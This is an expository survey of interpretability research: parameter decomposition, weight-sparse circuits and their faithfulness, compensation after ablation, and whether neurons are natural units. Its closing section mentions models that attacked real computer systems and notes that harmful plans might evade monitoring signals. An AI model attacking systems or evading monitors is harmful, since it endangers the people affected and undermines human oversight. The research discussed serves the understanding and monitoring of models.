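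Models that run the same block of layers several times show that a stage need not belong to one layer's weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that such models' predictions approached the right next token as the block repeated. The models did not consistently show the compression that some researchers expect in the middle stage.

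## Decomposing the weights, and training models with readable neurons

When a network's functions don't correspond to individual neurons, heads or layers, researchers can divide the network differently. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into pieces that may each span several neurons, heads or layers. Researchers can also train a new network to push each neuron towards a single role. A team at OpenAI has tried this by forcing most of the weights to be zero.

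### Pieces that add up to the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treated all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looked for pieces $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that add up to it. On any one input, a few pieces should be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each piece should also be simple, with matrices that read from and write to few directions. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one piece would ideally hold all the weights that store this fact, and removing that piece wouldn't change the network's output on text where the fact doesn't matter.

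In the toy model of superposition with three features in two dimensions, the weight matrix splits naturally into one piece for each feature's column:

$$(W_1\ \ W_2\ \ W_3) = (W_1\ \ 0\ \ 0) + (0\ \ W_2\ \ 0) + (0\ \ 0\ \ W_3)$$

If only feature 2 is present, the middle piece produces the same hidden vector as the whole matrix. Each piece has rank 1, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Singular value decomposition could not find these three pieces because it gives at most two terms for a matrix with two rows.

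To find such pieces without knowing the features, Braun and colleagues minimized a loss with three parts:

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term makes the pieces add up to the weights. In the second, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the pieces that matter most for input $x$, as estimated from gradients. $D$ measures how far the output with these weights is from the original output. In the third, $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of piece $c$ in weight matrix $l$. With $p$ between 0 and 1, this term roughly counts the directions a piece uses.

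With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the method found a piece for each column of the matrix. The average cosine similarity between a column and its piece was 0.996, although the pieces were about 6% too short.

A harder test used a network that computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. The method found a piece for each of the 100 functions, and each piece used several neurons that other pieces also used. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the pieces, the output changed little as long as the pieces for the active inputs remained. Some pieces also performed part of a second function, and removing those changed the output more.

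They then split the 50 neurons between two successive MLPs. Most pieces again matched a single function, now with weights in both layers, but more pieces than before combined two functions. A transcoder trained on either layer alone would have covered only part of each function.

The method still slightly favours pieces that stay in one layer. A mechanism that reads one direction and writes one direction in a single MLP has a total rank of 2, one for each weight matrix. If the same mechanism uses neurons in two MLPs, the total is 4, so the penalty is higher. In practice, each piece could also take up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the training settings, so Braun and colleagues considered the method suitable only for toy models.

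### Testing combinations of removals

Pieces can add up to the original weights $\theta$ and still be invented. In an extreme case described by Bushnaq and colleagues, someone could make up a separate piece for each training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, then add a last piece equal to $\theta$ minus all the others. The pieces would add up exactly and only one would be needed at a time, but they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes.

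Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, the 2025 successor to Braun and colleagues' method, addresses this by removing unneeded pieces in random combinations. It also saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank 1:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1$$

A second network predicts $g_c(x)$, the importance of piece $c$ on input $x$, as a number from 0 to 1. The method then draws each $m_c$ at random from the allowed range and checks that the output with $W'$ is close to the original. A piece with importance 1 always stays, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The lookup table would fail this test because pieces made up for other examples would often stay and change the output.

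Random removals can still miss a harmful combination. Suppose 50 pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 others each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, and removing a random half usually changes the logit by less than 1. But removing only the 50 that add to the logit lowers it by 5. So when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model in 2026, they also trained against an adversary that searches the pieces predicted to be unimportant for the most damaging combination to remove.

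### Pieces in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces for their four-layer model. About 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed at each token. When they removed every piece with a predicted importance of zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The layer where one query piece directs several heads to recent tokens uses 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. One value piece is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words about time such as "December". The spread of such pieces over several heads may partly come from the method, because the loss does not reward keeping a piece within one head.

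Some of the MLP pieces distinguish uses of a word. In "I'd like to do something like this", one piece is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second. Other pieces are polysemantic. One is active on female names and other words about women, but also in scientific text.

Six pieces in one MLP matrix are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all on colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of these pieces by hand so that it wrote in the direction of the token "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage to the text around emoticons than the manual edit did, but more to other text. The researchers chose this behaviour because the model had pieces devoted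 to it, so other edits would probably be harder.

The number of pieces in use depends little on how many are available, which avoids one of the main problems with learned dictionaries. When the researchers raised the number available from half to four times the original number, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of conventionally trained transcoders, judging by how well a language model could spot a text on which a piece or feature was inactive.

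The decomposition is less robust to a stronger adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can also exploit small amounts of noise from pieces that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

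Neurons also remain part of the computation, because the nonlinearity still acts on each one separately. Two pieces that write to the same neuron can therefore affect each other there. A list of the pieces active on a sentence leaves out these interactions, which the researchers have only begun to study.

#### Six pieces or 150

To see how pieces work together, Bushnaq and colleagues studied the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction with all the others removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

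The six pieces are an incomplete explanation, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove. They can produce the answer only if the pieces that would interfere with them are also removed. When the researchers included the adversary in the search, they needed 150 pieces, and the probability under adversarial removal was 0.443. This is still below the original 0.586, so the larger set is also incomplete.

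### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so it can use a feature spread over a thousand coordinates as easily as a feature on one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) allowed only a small share of the weights to be nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't use a feature spread over a thousand coordinates.

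The rotation argument for the residual stream also no longer holds in a weight-sparse model. A rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero, violating the sparsity constraint, so the stream's coordinates become a privileged basis.

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each optimizer step, training keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps falls over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. It also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. Gao and colleagues used small attention heads, with 16 dimensions each, because they had the impression that small heads were easier to interpret.

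They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The units were much smaller than whole heads: single neurons, single query, key and value coordinates, and single coordinates that a block reads from or writes to the stream. The search learns an on/off switch for each unit and replaces the units that are off with their average activation over the training data. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of units left on.

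At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

#### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. Given the code `print("hello`, for example, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

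1. Two neurons in the first MLP process the opening token. Through them, the MLP writes to one coordinate that is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and to another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first coordinate as its key. Its query is a positive constant, so the last token attends to the opening quotation mark, whichever kind it is.
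3. The head uses the second coordinate as its value, and copies it to the last token. A positive value raises the probability of `")`, and a negative value raises the probability of `')`.

The two neurons, the key and query coordinate, and the value coordinate have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they may also have other uses. On ordinary training text, the coordinate that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this coordinate as an especially clear example, and other units in the circuit are less specific.

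The researchers tested predictions from a second circuit on the whole model. The model closes a list with "]]" instead of "]" when the average of an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with "]]". These errors occurred in the unpruned model, so they are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit is.

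#### Capability and circuit size

With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and loss. This suggests that the trade-off between capability and interpretability eases as models grow, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

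Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they hope to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to combine sparse weights with sparse routing between experts.

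### Readable circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. On a task about question marks, however, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models do.

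One test used a nonsense task. The model should normally continue prompts such as "when Leo ran home," with "he" or "she", but Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 units. Finding a small circuit that performs a task therefore doesn't prove that the model contains a mechanism for it, although it is some reassurance that the nonsense task needed more units.

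Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the original models. In the pronoun task, one attention head normally attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the head attended equally to every token, and it still worked because the remaining value coordinates were active almost only on names. A reader of the circuit would therefore not know that the original model uses attention to find the name.

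Pruning also changed the roles of individual units. One unit was negative on women's names in the pruned model but positive on men's names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A label that correctly described such a unit in the pruned circuit would be wrong for the original model.

Pruned circuits could also behave differently from the original model on new prompts. Drori used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the prompts used for pruning always had different genders, so a circuit could match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near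 zero. Different random seeds produced circuits that followed different rules.

Normalization explains part of the problem. Suppose a few units contribute 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the full residual stream has length 10. Normalizing the stream to length 1 reduces their contribution to 0.1. If pruning shrinks the rest of the stream so that the total length is 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5 after normalization. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors made the circuits behave better on new prompts in one model but worse in another.

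#### How far the criticism reaches

Drori criticized the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set units outside the circuit to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which a unit outside the circuit may take any value it had in the training data. The bracket errors support at least one of their explanations without relying on the search, but the sixteenfold difference in circuit size needs checking with a better search method.

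One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition replied that they had seen similar problems in their own circuits, and recommended removing units at random or adversarially. The six pieces for "princess" show what can go wrong when a search is free to remove any units. It can remove important ones whose effects cancel, leaving a small circuit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The researcher suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same problem, but had not checked. Drori expects graphs whose units are chosen by estimated influence to be more faithful, because choosing them this way does not directly optimize task performance.

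### Training pressure and ordinary models

The privileged-basis argument applies equally to the neurons of dense and sparse transformers, so it can't explain why circuits in the sparse models are smaller. If the difference holds up under better tests, it must come from how the models are trained. Zero weights may not be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found that moderately sparse activations also helped.

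Ordinary training can produce some neurons with a clear role, like the one for state capitals in Llama. But next-token prediction does not require such neurons, and Bricken and colleagues found that it can even favour polysemantic ones. Parameter decomposition has the advantage of working on a model after ordinary training, whatever its neurons represent.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, learned maps that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon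 had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information where the bridges connect them, but the dense model could still compute it differently between those points.

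## What each answer means for analysing a model part by part

Weight-sparse models and bridges are still experiments on small networks. Anyone analysing an ordinary large model starts from the parts it already has, usually without knowing which of the four kinds of match between components and features applies. Ablation, labelling and circuit search produce a result in all four cases, and the result can look the same whether or not the part is a good unit.

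### The same experiment under each kind of match

In these invented examples, each number is how much a part adds to the logit of the right answer. The circuit search removes parts one at a time and keeps those whose removal lowers that logit by at least 0.5.

| Match | Example | Cost of removing one part | Cost of removing all the parts | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A neuron adds 2 on task 1 | 2 | 2 | The neuron |
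| One part, many features | A head adds 2 on task 1 and 2 on task 2 | 2 on each task | 2 on each task | The head |
| One feature, duplicate parts | Two heads contribute 3 each, but only the larger contribution counts | 0 | 3 | Neither head |
| One feature, many small parts | Ten heads add 0.3 each | 0.3 | 3 | No head |
| Many-to-many | Each pair of heads A, B and C shares one task, and both heads in the pair add 1 | 1 on two tasks | 2 on all three tasks | All three heads |

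A researcher who tests only task 1 gets identical results in the first two rows, so the head looks like a specialist. Examining the head on a broad range of text, as HeadVis does, is one way to find other tasks to test.

If heads A and B are duplicates, removing either one from the intact model changes nothing, so testing them individually misses both. A search that leaves each discarded part out while it tests the next will find one of them, but which one depends on the order. If it tests A first, it discards A. Removing B then lowers performance by 3, so it keeps B. In the opposite order it keeps A. Either head alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but the completeness score shows that the other head is missing from it, because removing only the head that was found from the intact model leaves all of the behaviour in place.

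Both searches miss the ten small heads because each removal loses only 0.3 logits, which is below the cut-off. The second search therefore discards heads that together supplied 3 logits. A limit on the total loss works better. With a limit of 0.5 logits, the search can remove one head but not a second, so it returns nine of the ten.

In the last row, the search correctly keeps all three heads, but no head can be removed to target one task without also harming another. Disabling the task that A and B share requires removing both heads. This reduces performance by 2 logits on that task and by 1 on each of the other two, so the unintended damage is, in total, as large as the intended damage.

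### How models compensate for missing parts

Trained models behave somewhat like the duplicate heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads took over from the missing name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention or MLP layer at a time.

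The researchers compared two quantities for each layer. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without going through any later layer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements each time because single ones gave noisy results.

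McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less.

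In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 3 would then have a total effect of about 0.9. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

The MLP response reduces the measured effect of removing a head without acting as a backup for it. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts two thirds of whatever the head added. Together they add 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is removed, so removing the head lowers the logit by 1 instead of 3. Researchers can distinguish the cases by comparing the direct effect of each later part before and after the ablation. A backup contributes more after the ablation, a duplicate was already contributing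 before it, and an MLP of this kind subtracts less.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their results don't identify which heads compensate, and all their prompts were about facts. They did rule out *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Researchers had suspected that it caused the compensation, but their model was trained without it. Multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor would not correct for compensation, because the amount varies from input to input after a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

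Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Independent random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

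Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The effect was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, appeared about a fifth of the way through and then grew, so the model learns it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. Patrawala and colleagues also found by intervention that a layer corrects more when the previous layer writes more strongly. Ablating a layer therefore also removes part of the next layer's correction. This affects labels too, because the next layer may partly remove a feature found in one layer's output.

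An ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without the region. Language models have no time to recover from an ablation, so their results resemble those of temporary silencing.

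### How close a match each purpose needs

These errors matter more for some purposes than for others.

*Predicting what removal does* doesn't require parts to match features. To find out what happens when head 12 is missing, we can remove it and measure the result, which includes any compensation by the rest of the model. The result holds for that kind of ablation on that kind of text. It doesn't predict what happens when head 12 is removed along with another head, as the duplicates show.

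*Pruning* doesn't need readable parts either, only a set of parts that the model can lose together with little effect on its performance. Scores for individual parts don't reliably identify such a set, because ten removals that each look harmless can together cause a loss of 3 logits. The developer also needs to test everything the smaller model should still do. Removing neurons across expert boundaries, for example, hurt programming performance.

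*Steering* needs a part, or a direction, that changes the intended behaviour and little else. Other parts can also contribute to the behaviour, provided the one being adjusted is strong enough. The head that adds 2 on each of two tasks is a bad choice, since doubling its output adds another 2 to both. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison by Marks and others in which ablating learned features was considerably more effective than ablating neurons. A part that is useful for changing a behaviour can still be a poor guide to how the model produces it, since the place where a fact seems to be stored is not necessarily the best place to edit it (Hase and others, cited in the same paper).

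*Explaining a mechanism* requires a closer match. The explanation has to identify the parts that matter, what each one does, and how they depend on one another. An ablation shows that a part is relevant, but many roles could produce the same drop in the logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends stating the proposed operation first and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities should not change. Such predictions are hard to state when the units split one operation arbitrarily or combine several.

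*Certifying that a model lacks a capability* is the most demanding purpose, because it requires a claim about every part and every combination of parts. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model cannot write working exploits for software flaws. Failing to find a head that writes exploits is weak evidence, because the capability could be spread over many heads. Even if the auditor finds such a head and removes it, another might take over. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. An auditor who works with dictionary entries instead must also account for the reconstruction error, since the capability could lie there.

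Mathematical guarantees cover part of this problem. Mueller and colleagues describe a method called LEACE, which provably prevents any linear classifier from using a concept. But the network's computation isn't linear. Suppose a concept is present when two coordinates have the same sign, as in $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and absent in $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average to zero, so a linear method has nothing to erase. Yet a single gated neuron that computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ gives 0.73 and 0.27 for the first group and −0.73 and −0.27 for the second, so its output is positive exactly when the concept is present.

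### Choosing units to suit the question

If purposes differ this much, perhaps no unit is right in general. Mueller and colleagues argue for this view using ideas from the study of causation. They call anything that carries an effect from input to output a *mediator*, whether it is a layer, a head, a neuron or a learned direction. (They use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those of the residual stream.) They measure the importance of mediator $z$ by its indirect effect,

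$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output, $z_1$ is the mediator's normal value on input $x$, and $\mathrm{do}(z = z_2)$ means that the researcher has set it to another value. The definition applies to any mediator, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind over another. That has to come from the question.

Some researchers consider whole layers or groups of neurons good enough for finding where in a model something happens, because there are few layers and one can test every neuron. Learned features are a better starting point for someone with no hypothesis about how a behaviour works, while someone with a detailed hypothesis can search for a subspace that matches it. The search learns a rotation of the activations, replaces part of the rotated vector with values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as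 the hypothesis predicts.

The last method works only if the researcher guesses the right variables. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers first looked for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Later work found that the network instead tracks pieces as "mine" and "my opponent's", labels that swap at every turn.

Even on this view, the choice isn't entirely free. Mueller and colleagues write that a complete and faithful circuit requires working at the level "where meaningful units of computation are actually represented". This implies that a network has such a level regardless of the researcher's question.

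### The case that networks have units of their own

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that the units are there to be discovered and are mostly neurons. He retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that later became common, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

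He also rejects some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2020 he and Olah concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responds to unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. He explains many other puzzling neurons by growth during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

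A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a *neuron pole*. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job.

The essay's measurements come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Because these activations were removed together, the result rules out the possibility that they add up to most of the computation, as the ten small heads do. It also partly answers the worry about labels based on strong activations, since the strong ones account for most of the computation.

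AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and other models used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because a vague label such as "sport" would often pass it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. Ablating the neuron causes damage, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the most that the method could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

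In the *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Accurate labels for every neuron wouldn't answer Hilton's objection, because they don't explain how the neurons work together.

Another reply tests how far the sparsity result extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both shares are well above the 7.8% in the Goodfire experiment. Explaining one prediction of a larger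 model therefore means examining more neurons, though these figures don't show whether each neuron has only one job.

### Bindings of roles and fillers

Some information may have units that are neither neurons nor single directions. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The network has to record which word fills which position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, from August 2026, proposes that it does so by *binding* each word (the filler) to its position (the role):

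$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers, and $W$ and $b$ turn the summed grid into an ordinary activation vector. Let "cats" be $(1, 0)$, "dogs" $(0, 1)$, subject $(1, 0)$ and object $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

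$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas adding the word vectors alone gives $(1, 1)$ for both.

The researchers fitted this formula to the representations of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL, and it approximated them closely. When they replaced a model's representation with the formula's output, the model's behaviour changed little or not at all. They could also edit a single binding. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

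The researchers' formula for bindings still worked for combinations it had not been fitted to. After fitting it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, they could use it for sentences in which it was the subject. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model has a separate feature for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". A weaker argument against that explanation is that 10,000 words and ten roles would take 100,000 features, while bindings need only 10,010 vectors.

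A sparse autoencoder could still learn separate entries for the two uses of "cats". Both labels would be right, but they wouldn't show what the entries have in common, and ablating one entry would leave the other in place. The successful edits show that the models use something very like these bindings. But the researchers proposed the roles, so a different set might fit equally well.

### When several accounts fit the evidence

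*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November 2026, generalizes this problem. It calls learned features *underdetermined* as mechanisms, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one set. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. If a neuron seems to carry information, researchers should check whether other neurons carry it too. For instance, neuroscientists could still read out an animal's task from its prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to that task.

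The duplicate heads are a small case of underdetermination. Removing either costs nothing and removing both costs 3. At least three mechanisms fit:

- Both heads write 3, and a later part uses only the larger value.
- Both heads write 3, and a later part adds them but cannot go above 3.
- One head writes 3, and the other writes nothing until the first is missing.

A researcher can identify the third mechanism by measuring each head's output in the intact model. To separate the first two, they can scale each head's output down to 1. The later part then outputs 1 if it takes the larger value and 2 if it adds the two.

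Joshi and colleagues call the set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Using more kinds of intervention makes the class smaller, but some explanations may always remain indistinguishable.

Even if neuron descriptions are accurate, a description in terms of bindings might predict the same behaviour, so accuracy doesn't prove that neurons are a network's only true units. Experiments can still eliminate some candidates, so the choice of units isn't arbitrary. The candidates that remain may be more abstract than any list of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that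 carried it out changed.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some laboratories are no longer waiting for this question to be settled. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the work on dictionaries and attention heads, had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

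One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

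This kind of monitoring needs a much looser match than a full explanation does. A signal that reliably rises when a model is about to do something harmful is useful even if it mixes the outputs of a hundred heads. But it can't certify that a model is safe, because a harmful plan might not produce the signal. Urgency partly motivated both changes, so they are weak evidence about whether networks have units of their own. Tigges and colleagues had published their case for neurons only three weeks before Anthropic's announcement.
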